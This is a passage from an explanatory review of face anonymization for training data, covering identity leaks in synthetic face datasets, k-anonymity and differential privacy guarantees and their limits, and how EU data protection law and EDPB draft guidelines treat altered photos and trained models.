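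CemiFace had by far the strongest leak, partly because five of the 55 images of each supposedly synthetic person were copies of real photos. Without these copies, the scores were 0.89 for identities and 0.49 for images, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. So the identities still looked more like real people than natural lookalikes do, although the individual images did not.

The leaked identities came from WebFace4M, the dataset used to train the recognition model that specified which identity the generator should draw. The generator's own training faces did not leak by this measure. Anonymizers such as NullFace and ID²Face also give their generators an identity as an embedding or a similar list of numbers, so their developers would need to check the new faces against the photos used to train both the recognition model and the generator.

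FALCO has more in common with SynMulti-PIE, which draws its identities from a GAN trained on FFHQ. The score of 22 is reassuring about such faces in general, but it cannot rule out a leak of one person's face. If 80 percent of a dataset scored 10 and the other 20 percent were exact copies scoring 100, the dataset would score only 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28. Borsukiewicz and colleagues recommend direct comparisons to find individual leaks.

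Their results also differ from those of their earlier review, *Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 25 synthetic face datasets and concluded that such data can replace real faces "without privacy compromise". The review listed CemiFace among the best public datasets because recognition software trained on it reached 93.2 percent accuracy, compared with 94.7 percent for CASIA-WebFace. The later paper explains that the review used a single recognition model and looked only for leaks from CASIA-WebFace. CemiFace scores below 50 against that collection even by the newer measure, so the review could not have found the leak from WebFace4M.

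### Partial tests of the whole process

No published study appears to have trained an image generator on face-replaced photos and then attacked it. Such a study would train one generator on the original photos and another on the anonymized ones, then try extraction and identity inference on both, using real photos of people in the collection and of people who were never in it. For now, the evidence on premise 3 comes from experiments that each cover only part of this process.

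*Unlocking Pre-trained Image Backbones for Semantic Image Synthesis* (2023) used photos with blurred faces to train OASIS, a generator that draws a scene from a map of where each object belongs. The score for how well the generated objects matched the map fell by 5.0 points on COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes, and by 0.4 points on the street scenes of Cityscapes. The paper did not test what the generator revealed about the people in the photos.

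Dombrowski, Nützel and colleagues (2026), in *TraceDiffusion*, did look for people from the training data in a generator's output, but their generator had learned from real faces. They trained one diffusion model to follow a person's identity and another to follow only attributes such as hair colour. To create a new face, they start from a training photo and combine the two models' predictions:

ε̂ = ε_c + w · (ε_c − ε_i),

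where ε_c is the prediction from the attributes and ε_i the prediction from the identity. With w = −1, only the identity prediction remains, and 96.9 percent of the results on CelebA matched the person in the starting photo. With w = 1, the formula steers away from that person, and only 1.3 percent matched.

Like NullFace, the method starts from noise that it recovers from the photo itself. Much of the resulting face comes from that noise, so the first figure does not mean that the model had memorized nearly everyone. A more informative check compared the steered faces with the whole training set. A separate program matched 5.6 percent of them to some other person in the training data, but it also matched 5.4 percent of real photos of people who were not in that data. The steered faces therefore resembled other people in the training data hardly more often than strangers' faces did.

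This suggests that the clinic could share newly generated pictures instead of its altered photos or a model trained on them. On CelebA, the pictures remained almost as useful for training, and the classifier's score fell by 0.12 percentage points. On chest X-rays, steering away from the patient lowered the score by 3.78 points, mostly on chronic changes to the body's structure. Those changes are signs of disease, but they also persist from one X-ray to the next and help identify the patient.

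## What k-anonymity and differential privacy guarantee

Every result so far comes from a particular attack, and a better attack could overturn it. A formal guarantee limits all attacks of a certain kind, including ones nobody has invented yet. Research on faces mostly uses k-anonymity, which hides each person in a group of at least k people, and differential privacy, which uses random noise to limit the influence of any single record. How well either protects the waiting-room patient depends on what its proof covers.

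### Hiding one face among k

Newton, Sweeney and Malin (2003), in *Preserving Privacy by De-identifying Facial Images*, wanted a guarantee because simpler methods had failed their tests. Recognition software identified only 2 percent of people when a bar covered their eyes, but it identified all of them once the attacker put the same bar on the gallery photos and retrained the software.

Their algorithm, k-Same, needs a collection with exactly one photo per person:

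1. It picks a face and finds the k − 1 faces most similar to it.
2. It averages these k faces, pixel by pixel.
3. It publishes k copies of the average and removes the k originals from the pool.
4. It repeats this until fewer than 2k faces are left, and averages those together.

Suppose a clinic has four patients, each face consists of only two pixels, and k is 2:

| Patient | Original pixels | Published pixels |
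|---|---|---|
| Anna | 100, 60 | 105, 65 |
| Bea | 110, 70 | 105, 65 |
| Carla | 200, 150 | 195, 155 |
| Dora | 190, 160 | 195, 155 |

The published faces of Anna and Bea are identical, so software cannot tell them apart. If it labels both "Anna", it is right once and wrong once. When k people share the same published face, no program can name the right person with a probability above 1/k. In tests with 805 faces, the software's success rate stayed below this limit.

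Averaging also blurs the attributes that a developer wants to keep. *Integrating Utility into Face De-Identification* (Gross, Airoldi and colleagues, 2005) proposed k-Same-Select, which sorts the photos into classes, such as women and men, and averages only within a class. But each added attribute makes the classes smaller, and a class with fewer than k people has to merge with another. *k-Same-Net* (2017) uses a neural network to blend several people into one realistic face.

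Even when the guarantee holds, an attacker might identify all k people by name and act against them as a group, as Newton and colleagues point out. At the clinic, everyone in the group is a patient, so the attacker could learn that Anna was treated there without knowing which face is hers.

### How the 1/k guarantee breaks

Photo collections rarely meet the requirement of one photo per person. Suppose k is 3 and the clinic has two photos of Anna. Because her pose and the lighting differ between them, k-Same averages one photo with those of Bea and Carla, and the other with those of Dora and Elsa. An attacker who sees the same jacket in both averaged pictures can infer that they show the same woman. Only Anna is in both groups, so her risk of being identified rises from one in three to certainty.

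Adding images later causes a similar problem. If the clinic runs k-Same again on the larger collection, Anna may end up in a new group that the attacker can compare with the old one. If it instead averages each new patient with earlier ones, an attacker who knows the earlier patients can rule them out. Croft, Sack and Shi (2021), in *Obfuscation of Images via Differential Privacy*, simulated two organizations that anonymize photos separately and have 50 people in common. Their attacker combined both versions of each face and identified people at a rate far above the 1/k limit. This is a worst case, because the attacker knew exactly who was in each group.

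The guarantee also applies only to the face. Newton and colleagues warn that clothes, behaviour and companions can still identify someone. If the view through the clinic's window reveals the town, and two of the three candidates live on another continent, the average face no longer protects the third.

Todt and colleagues had to modify k-Same to test it, because the celebrities in their dataset had about 27 photos each. They averaged each photo with photos of nine people who appeared nowhere else in the experiment. This works for any number of photos per person, but the 1/k proof no longer applies because only one of the ten people is in the attacker's gallery.

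### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy compares what a method would release from two neighbouring datasets, D and D′, which differ in one record. A randomized method M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

If ε is small, any output is almost as likely without the record as with it, so the output reveals little about whether the record was included. The term δ allows for a small probability that this limit fails. Researchers usually set δ below one divided by the number of records.

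Suppose an attacker already suspects that a record is in the data. When δ is zero, no output can multiply the odds of this by more than e^ε:

| ε | Largest change in the odds | A suspicion of 1% rises to at most | A suspicion of 50% rises to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% | 73% |
| 6 | 403 times | 80% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.6% | 99.995% |

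These are upper limits, and a real attack may achieve much less, but with an ε of 10 the proof alone rules out very little.

Croft and colleagues recommend differential privacy because it avoids the weaknesses of k-Same. Its guarantee holds whatever an attacker already knows, since it limits only what the release adds to that knowledge. Repeated releases weaken the guarantee by a known amount. Two releases with ε₁ and ε₂ together satisfy differential privacy with ε₁ + ε₂. Further processing of the output cannot weaken the guarantee if the processing uses nothing else from the original data.

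### A proof about single pixels

The formula does not define a record. In work on images, a record can be one pixel, one image or all the data about one person, and the same ε gives a different guarantee in each case. If two datasets differ in d records instead of one, the factor e^ε becomes e^(dε).

DP Snow, a method that John and colleagues published in 2020, turns a random share of an image's pixels grey. In its proof, two images are neighbours if they differ in one pixel. With half the pixels grey, the method satisfies the formula with ε = 0 and δ = 0.5. If the differing pixel turns grey, nobody can tell which of the two images was the original. The δ of 0.5 is the probability that this pixel stays visible, in which case the protection fails and anyone can identify the original.

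Photos of two different people differ in thousands of pixels. The chance that the noise covers all of even ten particular pixels is about one in a thousand, so the proof guarantees almost no protection for a whole face.

Todt and colleagues reversed DP Snow almost completely in the experiments described earlier. Of the 224 by 224 pixels in each image, about 25,000 stayed untouched. One simple attack fills in each grey pixel from its eight neighbours. This works because neighbouring pixels in a photo usually have similar colours, and all eight are grey only 0.4 percent of the time. The attack cannot recover every colour exactly, but approximate colours are enough. The formula still holds for each pixel, but hiding a pixel achieves little when its colour can be estimated from the pixels around it.

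A larger unit requires much more noise. DP Pix averages the pixels in square blocks and then adds random noise to each block, with an average size of

255 · m / (ε · b²),

where m is the number of pixels in which neighbouring images may differ and b the width of a block. Todt and colleagues used m = 16, b = 12 and ε = 5, which gives noise of about 6 brightness levels out of 256. To treat a whole face of 100 by 100 pixels as the unit, m would have to be 10,000. The noise would then average about 3,500 levels, and nothing of the picture would be left.

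### Noise on the identity embedding

Adding the noise to a description of the face instead of to its pixels does much less damage to the picture. Wen, Song and colleagues (2021), in *IdentityDP*, split a photo X into an identity embedding r(X) and a set of attribute features g(X), which carry the pose, expression, lighting and background. They add noise to the embedding and let a generator h draw the new picture:

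r̃ = r(X) + Laplace(Δ/ε),  X̂ = h(r̃, g(X)).

Here Δ is the largest distance between the embeddings of any two faces, so any two faces count as neighbours in the proof. This makes the guarantee far more useful than one defined over single pixels. Someone who saw only the noisy embedding r̃ could learn only a limited amount about whose face it came from.

But the clinic would publish the picture, and the guarantee covers only the identity embedding. Wen and colleagues argue that the picture has the same guarantee because further processing cannot weaken it, but the generator also receives g(X), which comes from the original photo without any noise. If one patient sat in front of a blue wall and another in front of a white one, the wall in the finished picture would distinguish them with certainty, whatever the ε. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover any identity that remains in the attribute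 features, and Wen and colleagues mention rare hairstyles, beards and glasses among the things their system keeps.

Their measurements suggest that this matters. With ε = 6, the commercial service Azure Face judged 90.8 percent of the new faces to be different people from the originals. With ε = 1.1, which adds much more noise, the figure rose only to 91.5 percent. If the embedding were the only source of identity, the extra noise should have helped more. DeepPrivacy, which offers no formal guarantee, reached 96.1 percent.

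A smaller problem is that Wen and colleagues measured Δ on their test photos. A new patient with an unusual face could be farther from the others than Δ allows, and would then get weaker protection than the stated ε.

Croft and colleagues close the main gap by having a network draw the entire picture from noisy identity features and a chosen expression. None of the original pixels reach the output. In exchange, they relax the formula so that the protection depends on how similar two faces are:

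Pr[M(X₁) = R] ≤ e^(ε · d(X₁, X₂)) · Pr[M(X₂) = R],

where the distance d runs from 0 to 1. They use values of ε in the hundreds. With ε = 300, the factor is about 20 for two faces at a distance of 0.01, but about ten trillion at a distance of 0.1. The method makes it hard to tell a patient from her near-doubles, but the formula promises practically nothing about telling her from people who look different. An ε of 300 here and an ε of 6 in IdentityDP are not on the same scale, so a clinic could not choose between the two systems by comparing the numbers.

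### Training a generator privately

Differential privacy can also apply to the training of a model. The developers then leave the photos as they are and limit what the model can learn from each one. The standard method is DP-SGD, a variant of the usual training procedure. At each step, the program takes a random batch of about B images and computes for each image i the gradient gᵢ, the change to the model that this image calls for. It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit C, adds random noise and updates the model with

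(1/B) · [ Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + C · σ · z ],

where z is a list of random numbers and σ sets the strength of the noise. No image can move the model by more than C, and the noise hides movements of that size. The developers then add up the privacy loss over all steps to get the final ε and δ.

The guarantee covers the finished model and every picture anyone generates with it. It limits both extraction and membership inference, even for an attacker who downloads the model and knows how the developers trained it.

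Differential privacy lowers the quality of generated images, especially at higher resolutions. *DPImageBench* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 methods for generating images with differential privacy, most of which use DP-SGD. The table shows the best results on CelebA's faces at ε = 10. A lower Fréchet inception distance means more realistic images. The last column gives the accuracy of a gender classifier trained only on generated faces. A classifier trained on the real photos reached 97.7 percent.

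| Image size | Best Fréchet inception distance | Best classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 8.1 | 94.2% |
| 64 × 64 | 23.6 | 92.7% |
| 128 × 128 | 59.4 | 83.6% |

The figures in the two columns sometimes come from different methods. At 128 by 128 pixels, the method with the best images produced a classifier that was only 68.9 percent accurate. Larger images need more precise updates, which the noise disturbs. Recognizing a strained expression would probably require more detail than recognizing gender, so the clinic's results would likely be worse than these.

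At the much stricter setting of ε = 1, the best classifier for 32-by-32 faces still reached 90.8 percent accuracy, but its generator had first trained on public images. The best methods without public data have improved quickly. *From Easy to Hard* (2025) introduced DP-FETA, which trains first on noisy averages of many photos and then on individual photos. At ε = 10, it lowered the Fréchet inception distance by an average of 28.8 percent compared with the best earlier method. Its successor, FETA-Pro, adds an intermediate stage for learning textures and edges. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *From Easy to Hard++* that this lowered the distance on CelebA by a further 20.2 percent at ε = 1.

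The guarantee does not cover public images used in earlier training, such as web photos used to pretrain a model. The 2025 benchmark therefore does not accept the web collection LAION as public data.

A published proof can also be wrong. The benchmark paper argues that one method, DP-Promise, does not strictly satisfy differential privacy. The paper does not test the other methods for leaks, partly because it found no suitable test for image generators.

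### Why the unit should be a person

In both papers by Gong and colleagues, datasets are neighbours if they differ in one image. CelebA has about 20 photos per person. For someone with 20 photos, an ε of 1 per image only guarantees an ε of 20 for the person, and e^20 is about 485 million. The allowance δ also grows. If the clinic filmed a patient for 72 hours and kept one frame per minute, it would have 4,320 images of her, and the per-image guarantee would be practically meaningless for her as a person.

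A person's jacket might appear in hundreds of training frames. DP-SGD would limit what the model learns from each frame, but the frames all push the model in the same direction, so it could still learn the jacket. Identity inference exploits this repetition in practice.

Person-level protection requires neighbouring datasets to differ in all of one person's photos. Developers could combine the gradients of all her photos and shorten the result to C, so that she has no more influence than someone with a single photo. They could also keep only a few photos of each person. Relying on a lower ε per image would be harder, because guaranteeing an ε of 1 for someone with 20 photos would require 0.05 per image, and the lowest value in the 2025 benchmark is 0.2.

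Developers must also know which photos show the same person. A clinic can usually look this up in its records, although it could easily miss a visitor in the background of patients' photos. For photos from the web, developers would need face recognition, which makes mistakes.

Person-level protection still lets a model learn what many people's photos have in common. If every patient were photographed in the same waiting room, removing one patient's photos would change the model little, and it could reproduce the room. This might reveal which clinic supplied the photos, but not who was treated there.

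### Face replacement, private training or both

Face replacement and private training protect against different people:

| Method | Someone who holds the training images | Someone who has only the model |
|---|---|---|
| Face replacement alone | Sees a synthetic face, but also the real clothes, room and some facial geometry | May get copies of whatever the altered images still show, with no proven limit |
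| Private training alone | Sees the real face | Faces a proven limit on what the model reveals about each image or person |
| Both | Sees the same as with face replacement alone | Faces the proven limit, and any training image that leaks shows a synthetic face |

Private training alone would be enough for a clinic that keeps its photos secure and publishes only the model. The clinic could also share pictures generated by that model, because the guarantee covers them too. If outside developers receive the photos, private training doesn't stop them from recognizing the patient. Her protection then depends on the face replacement and on whether the jacket and the room are also altered.

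When a clinic anonymizes its photos and then trains a model on them with differential privacy, the privacy guarantee normally extends to the original photos. If the anonymizer processes each photo separately, changing one original changes only one training image, so ε stays the same. k-Same doesn't meet this condition, because removing one patient can change the groups and therefore the average faces of many others.

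The combination is hardest to achieve with small collections. DP-SGD divides its noise by the batch size, and the 2025 benchmark used batches of 4,096 and 16,384 images in one comparison. A clinic with 300 patients cannot reduce the noise this way, especially if it counts each patient as one record. It would have to accept poor images, a high ε or a model pretrained on other people's photos.

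## When the law treats images and models as anonymous

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous information. If the clinic's altered waiting-room photo is anonymous, the GDPR does not restrict a developer from copying it, publishing it or training a model on it. If it is personal data, the developer needs a legal basis for each of these uses and must meet stricter conditions when the photo reveals something about the patient's health.

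The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, interprets the law in *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that updates an opinion from 2014. The EDPB starts with two questions: whether the information relates to a person, and whether someone can identify that person. A picture of a person relates to that person by its content. The altered photo still shows the patient's posture, build and expression, so it still relates to the patient, and its status depends on whether someone can identify them.

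The EDPB interprets identifying someone as distinguishing them from others in a given context, even without a name, in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. It gives the example of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs. If only one person does both, "the person in a black suit who is also walking a dog" identifies that person. This is broader than a match in a gallery, which is what most tests of face replacement measure.

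### Means reasonably likely to be used

The GDPR considers only means of identification that someone is "reasonably likely" to use. For data to be anonymous, the likelihood of identification must be insignificant in reality, though it need not be zero. According to the EU's Court of Justice, it can be insignificant when the law prohibits identification or when identification is practically impossible, for example because it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money or labour.

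The EDPB tells organizations to judge this by objective factors, such as how detailed the data are, who has access, what additional information exists and what it would cost to obtain. Several arguments that a clinic might make carry little weight under the draft:

- **Nobody would bother to look for the patient.** The EDPB warns against relying on a lack of motivation, because motives are hard to prove and can change, and people sometimes identify others by accident.
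- **The developer lacks the skill.** If the developer could easily hire someone to identify the patient, that still counts as a means the developer is likely to use.
- **The developer has signed a promise not to try.** A contract can support technical protection, but the EDPB does not treat it as equivalent to a legal ban, since the parties can revise or ignore it.
- **It would be illegal.** The EDPB assumes that people obey the law unless there is concrete evidence to the contrary, such as weak enforcement or earlier violations in similar situations.

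The EDPB's position on contracts is in dispute. In May 2026 its chair, Talus (2026), sent the European Commission comments on how Google should anonymize search data before sharing it with competitors. *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* (Rijo, 2026) reports a lawyer's objection that the EDPB accepted anonymization backed by contracts in those comments. Talus had described the comments as "highly contextual" and warned that the same measures might not be enough in other cases, so a clinic could hardly rely on them for its photos.

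Identification may also become easier over time. The EDPB writes that most known identification techniques need few resources and run on ordinary computers, and it expects AI agents to make them even cheaper. Finding the additional information, such as a second photo of the patient, often costs more, but AI may reduce this cost too.

If identification becomes likely enough, anonymous data become personal again, and whoever processes them is accountable under the GDPR. The EDPB therefore recommends periodic reassessment. A clinic can reassess the photos on its own server every year and withdraw any that have become risky. Once it publishes photos, it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded, so the decision to publish has to allow for attacks that do not exist yet.

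### One photo in different hands

In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. The case began with the 2017 collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte.

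The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, explained in its pleading that each comment carried a code instead of its author's name (EDPS, 2025). The SRB kept the information linking the codes to the authors. This is pseudonymization, which removes a person's identity from the data but keeps the means of restoring it elsewhere. Some authors complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte. The EDPS agreed, but a lower court annulled its decision.

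According to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), pseudonymized data do not count as personal data "in all cases and for every person", because pseudonymization may effectively prevent others from identifying anyone. The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte, because that duty applied when it collected the comments, and it could then identify who had written them. The Court set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back.

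The ruling does not make every coded dataset anonymous for its recipient. In the full judgment, reproduced by the legal research service Lexploria, the Court sets two conditions. Deloitte must be unable to undo the protective measures, and the measures must actually prevent the firm from attributing the comments by other means, such as checking them against other information.

The clinic could meet the first condition by giving the developer numbered photos and keeping the list of patients to itself. The second is much harder to meet with a photo than with a written comment, because a photo contains many details, such as the patient's jacket, that someone can compare with other pictures even without her name.

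The Court also said that if a recipient passes the data to someone who may have reasonable means of identifying people, the data are personal for that transfer and for any later processing by the new recipient. The EDPB adds that the data also become personal, indirectly, for whoever passes them on. A research group that could not itself identify the patient would therefore have to treat her photo as personal data if it planned to post it online.

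### Three criteria for testing a dataset

For the technical part of the assessment, the EDPB proposes three criteria:

| Criterion | The data meet it if |
|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | They contain no unique combination of attributes that relates to one individual |
| No Linkage | Nobody can match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record of the same individual in another dataset |
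| No Inference | Nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" inference from them |

A record is everything in the dataset that is known to relate to one individual. The EDPB says that a record in a collection of face photos may consist of one, several or all of a person's photos. If the clinic gives a patient the same synthetic face in 500 frames, all 500 frames belong to one record, and an attacker can combine the clues in them. A new face in each frame would help only if nothing else, such as the jacket, linked the frames.

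An inference is specific if it concerns a single identified or identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights and interests, relies on the dataset, and could not come from general knowledge. General knowledge is enough to infer that someone in a waiting room may be ill, but not that a particular patient was in distress there on a certain afternoon.

A dataset that meets all three criteria is anonymous, and one that fails any of them needs further analysis but may still be anonymous. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* (2026) describes the EDPB's example of a cinema survey with 30 free-text questions. Almost every set of answers is unique, so the survey fails No Record Isolation. But nothing connects any set of answers to an identifiable person, so the survey can still count as anonymous. When someone can link two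 datasets, the EDPB asks whether the combined information directly identifies anyone. If it doesn't, the combined data go through the three criteria again.

Organizations can apply the criteria in two ways. In the simplified approach, they consider only whether identification is possible, regardless of who might attempt it. In the contextual approach, they consider who could obtain the data and what each of those people could do. The simplified approach is more cautious than the law requires, so data that fail it are not necessarily personal.

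### The waiting-room photo, published and kept private

Suppose the clinic has replaced the patient's face but kept her expression, pose, jacket and surroundings. It could publish the photo, or it could give it to an independent research group whose members have never met the patients and who keep the photo on a secure server. Under the draft guidelines, the two cases would probably turn out as follows:

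| Criterion | Published photo | Closed research group |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | Fails, because the jacket, build, pose and room together fit only one patient | Fails for the same reason |
| No Linkage | Fails if anyone can match the photo to another picture of her | Fails if someone with access can match it to a picture they can find |
| No Inference | Fails if such a match reveals that she was a distressed patient | Fails in the same circumstances |

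The first result is the same in both cases because No Record Isolation normally depends only on the data. As with the cinema survey, though, a unique photo can still be anonymous if its uniqueness does not help anyone single out the person in it, so the outcome depends on linkage.

After publication, the clinic would have to consider everyone who might see the photo. The EDPB's list of people who may be relevant includes friends, colleagues, neighbours and investigative journalists. A neighbour might recognize the patient by her jacket without any software, and the patient's daughter may have posted a picture from the same afternoon. An outsider could also search for the patient with recognition software trained on the anonymizer's output. Such software has matched redrawn portraits to ordinary photos far more often than chance. The published photo would therefore probably be personal data.

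For the closed group, the clinic could follow another of the EDPB's examples, in which a research institute holds a table of patient data. Anyone who knew a patient's sex, year of birth and approximate postcode, and knew that the patient was in the table, could find the diagnosis. The institute concludes that its staff do not know who is in the table. It accepts that hackers might steal the data, but considers it extremely unlikely that the stolen table would reach people who know the patients.

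This reasoning would cover the neighbour, but only partly cover the rest. A patient's diagnosis is seldom online, but their profile picture may be, and any member of the research group could compare it with the photo. The clinic would need tests with adapted attackers to show that such a comparison would not work. The EDPB encourages access controls but says that they cannot make data anonymous by themselves.

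The clinic could strengthen its case for anonymity by changing the picture further. According to the EDPB, data are likely to meet No Linkage if nobody has recorded them elsewhere and they do not correlate with similar information about the same person. One of its examples is a physiological state that varies over time and is shared by many patients. A strained expression resembles such a state, unlike the shape of a nose. If the clinic removed the jacket and the room and let a generator draw the face from labels alone, a closed group might well be able to treat the result as anonymous. A picture that preserves the detailed expression and the geometry of the face would be much harder to defend as anonymous.

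The group must also be independent. The EDPB distinguishes a research institute that decides for itself how to use a hospital's data from a company that processes data on someone else's behalf, known as a processor. For a processor, the test is whether the client can identify people. If the clinic hired a firm to train its distress model, the clinic would still have the original photos and the appointment list, so the altered photos would be personal data for the firm too, even if nobody at the firm could identify a patient.

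The altered photos would normally remain personal data for the clinic itself while it kept the originals. Reversible anonymizers add a further difficulty. The EDPB writes that encryption can support anonymization but differs from it because encryption is meant to be reversible. It also writes that organizations should consider whether someone could decrypt the data without the key. Researchers have already restored faces from several reversible systems without the key.

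### Why one identifiable patient is enough

Research papers usually report a re-identification rate for a whole dataset, but the draft guidelines require the likelihood of identification to be insignificant for every person in it. Protection may vary from person to person, but if one person remains identifiable, the entire dataset counts as containing personal data unless the organization handles that person's data separately. The clinic could therefore remove the photo of a patient with a distinctive scar and assess the remaining photos.

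An attack that works against only one person also counts as successful, provided the attacker has enough confidence in the result. In one of the EDPB's examples, an attacker infers the salaries of all employees in a large organization and gets one right. Because the attacker cannot tell which one, the attack does not violate No Inference.

This makes the reliability of individual matches more important than their average number. Suppose an attacker compares photos of 300 patients with a gallery of the same 300 people, and sets the threshold so high that two strangers match only once in a million comparisons. The expected number of false matches is

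300 × 299 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.09.

If the search also finds one true match, the share of matches that are correct is about

1 / (1 + 0.09) ≈ 92 percent.

The dataset in this example would probably not be legally anonymous, because the attacker has good reason to believe the one match, even though many papers would present a re-identification rate of 0.3 percent as a success. An attack that ranks the right person first for a quarter of the photos may be less of a legal problem if the attacker cannot tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. Few papers give the information needed to distinguish these cases, so their results support premise 4 even less in law than in a technical assessment.

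### When the altered images remain personal data

Face replacement can be useful under the GDPR even when it does not make the images anonymous. The original photos remain subject to the law. Replacing the faces is itself a use of personal data, so it needs a legal basis and, for health data, one of the GDPR's specific exemptions. The clinic must tell patients what it is doing, keep records of its tests and not call the photos "anonymous" if people in them remain identifiable.

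A shop that films its customers processes their personal data before any software replaces their faces, which contradicts the broadest marketing claims for face replacement. The shop needs a legal basis under the GDPR for that processing, though it may be something other than the customers' consent.

Private companies that collect training data from the web often rely on "legitimate interest", which requires them to weigh their own interests against those of the people in the data. Anonymizing the data immediately and deleting the originals count in the company's favour. Another EDPB consultation draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), suggests that developers consider synthetic data before they collect personal data. After collection, they could replace some or all of the real data with synthetic data where feasible, or anonymize or pseudonymize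 it. Replacing faces in a collection such as CommonPool would therefore help to justify the processing, even though names in captions and faces the detector missed would keep the collection under the GDPR.

### Models and synthetic images

Whether a trained model counts as anonymous depends on whether people can get personal data out of it. In Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024, the EDPB concluded that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that queries would produce such data, whether or not the user intended it. Regulators have to decide this case by case.

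The 2026 draft applies No Inference to AI models and synthetic data. Both represent patterns in the original data instead of individual records, but a prompt with additional information may still reveal something new about a particular person. The EDPB also mentions membership inference. If an attacker can work out that Alex's data went into an anonymized dataset about a rowing club, the attacker learns that Alex is a member.

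A model can legitimately produce personal information about people who were never in its training data. In the EDPB's example, a bank uses anonymized records of old loans to learn which applicants tend to default, then predicts whether a new customer will. The prediction is personal data about the customer, but it does not make the old loan records personal. Similarly, if the clinic's finished model detected distress in a new patient, it would reveal something about that patient's health but nothing about the people in the training photos.

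To tell general patterns from leaks, the EDPB recommends tracing how an inference comes about. Where this is impossible, as it often is with a neural network, an organization can compare two versions of the result. Let D be the original dataset, D′ the same dataset without any data about one person, and A the anonymization process. The organization tries to draw the same inference about that person from

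A(D) and A(D′).

If it works equally well with both, it does not depend on that person's data. If it works only with A(D), it does.

For the clinic, A would include both the face replacement and the training of the generator. The clinic would train one generator on all the altered photos and another on all except those of the waiting-room patient. If only the first can reproduce her jacket, it learned the jacket from her photos. If both reproduce the waiting room equally well, the room can be learned from other patients' photos, so its presence in generated images does not show that she was in the collection.

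Differential privacy makes the same comparison when its unit is a person, but it limits the difference for every possible output, while an experiment covers only the prompts that someone tries. Training also involves chance, so two generators trained on identical photos may differ. The clinic would need several training runs with and without the patient to separate her influence from random variation, and repeating this for 300 patients could be expensive.

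D′ must also exclude everything about the patient, including duplicates, captions and frames in which she appears behind someone else. Otherwise both generators could learn the jacket, and the clinic would wrongly conclude that it was general knowledge. Using a pretrained model that had already learned from photos of her could cause the same error.

By the data processing inequality, a model trained only on truly anonymous photos should be anonymous to anyone for whom the photos are anonymous. But a finding that the photos are anonymous to a closed group does not extend to everyone who downloads the model. The patient's daughter was not a relevant person while the photos stayed on a secure server, but she becomes one when the generator is public and can reproduce the jacket.

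### The dispute over the relative approach

*EDPS v SRB* confirmed the relative approach, in which whether data count as personal depends on who holds them. The EDPS, supported by the EDPB, had argued against this approach because the law refers to identification by the controller, meaning the organization that decides how and why to use the data, "or by another person". The EDPS argued that if the SRB could identify the authors, it should not matter that Deloitte could not.

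The two bodies also feared that a controller could take data outside the law by sending them to someone without the key, even if the recipient's use of them created serious risks. The recipient might then share or publish the data, or send them to another country, without the GDPR's restrictions.

The SRB and the European Commission defended the relative approach. The Court found that the rules on reasonably likely means would have no practical effect if pseudonymized data were personal for everyone in every case. It answered the concern about evasion by pointing to its rule on later recipients. *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach* (Chiara, 2025) interprets the judgment as endorsing that approach.

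Some of the remaining disagreement is about how to apply the ruling. In *Between nuance and caution*, the legal scholar Stalla-Bourdillon warns against replacing established methods of disclosure control with subjective judgments about each case. She also warns against defining personal data so narrowly that the harm of singling people out, for example by profiling them, is downplayed. The EDPB (2026) reports that some participants in a consultation event wanted it to reconsider whether singling someone out should count as identification. Others replied that an advertiser can target a person through an online identifier without knowing their name.

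Other critics find the draft guidelines too demanding. *Anonymisation After SRB*, an opinion piece on the guidelines, supports the relative approach and the treatment of general patterns, but argues that the long list of possible attackers could make every assessment a search for the worst case. It also argues that the EDPB gives too little weight to audits, access controls and contracts, and sets no clear rule for how often to reassess. The law firm Stephenson Harwood, in *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), considers the draft stricter than many organizations' current practice on processors, legal prohibitions and contracts.

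Both sides have a point about photos of people. A rule that treats the patient's picture as equally dangerous on a secure server and on a public website doesn't help her, and it would give the clinic less reason to keep the picture on the server. But the Court's safeguard for later recipients works only if someone foresees where the data will go. Image collections are easy to copy, and a recipient who believes they are anonymous has little reason to track the copies.

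### Changes under negotiation

The EDPB took comments on the draft from 8 July to 30 October 2026 and can still change it before adopting final guidelines. The law firm Freshfields, in *Anonymous or not?* (2026), expected the draft's essence to stay the same.

The underlying law may also change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. Under its amended definition of personal data, information would not be personal for an entity that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person it relates to. The Commission presented this as a codification of *EDPS v SRB*.

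In February 2026 the EDPB and the EDPS objected that the proposal went further than the judgment. PPC Land reports that they singled out a clause under which data would not become personal for an organization merely because a later recipient could identify someone. A research group might then treat the waiting-room photo as anonymous even if it was about to send the photo to someone with the means to identify her. The Court had ruled that such a transfer can make the data personal.

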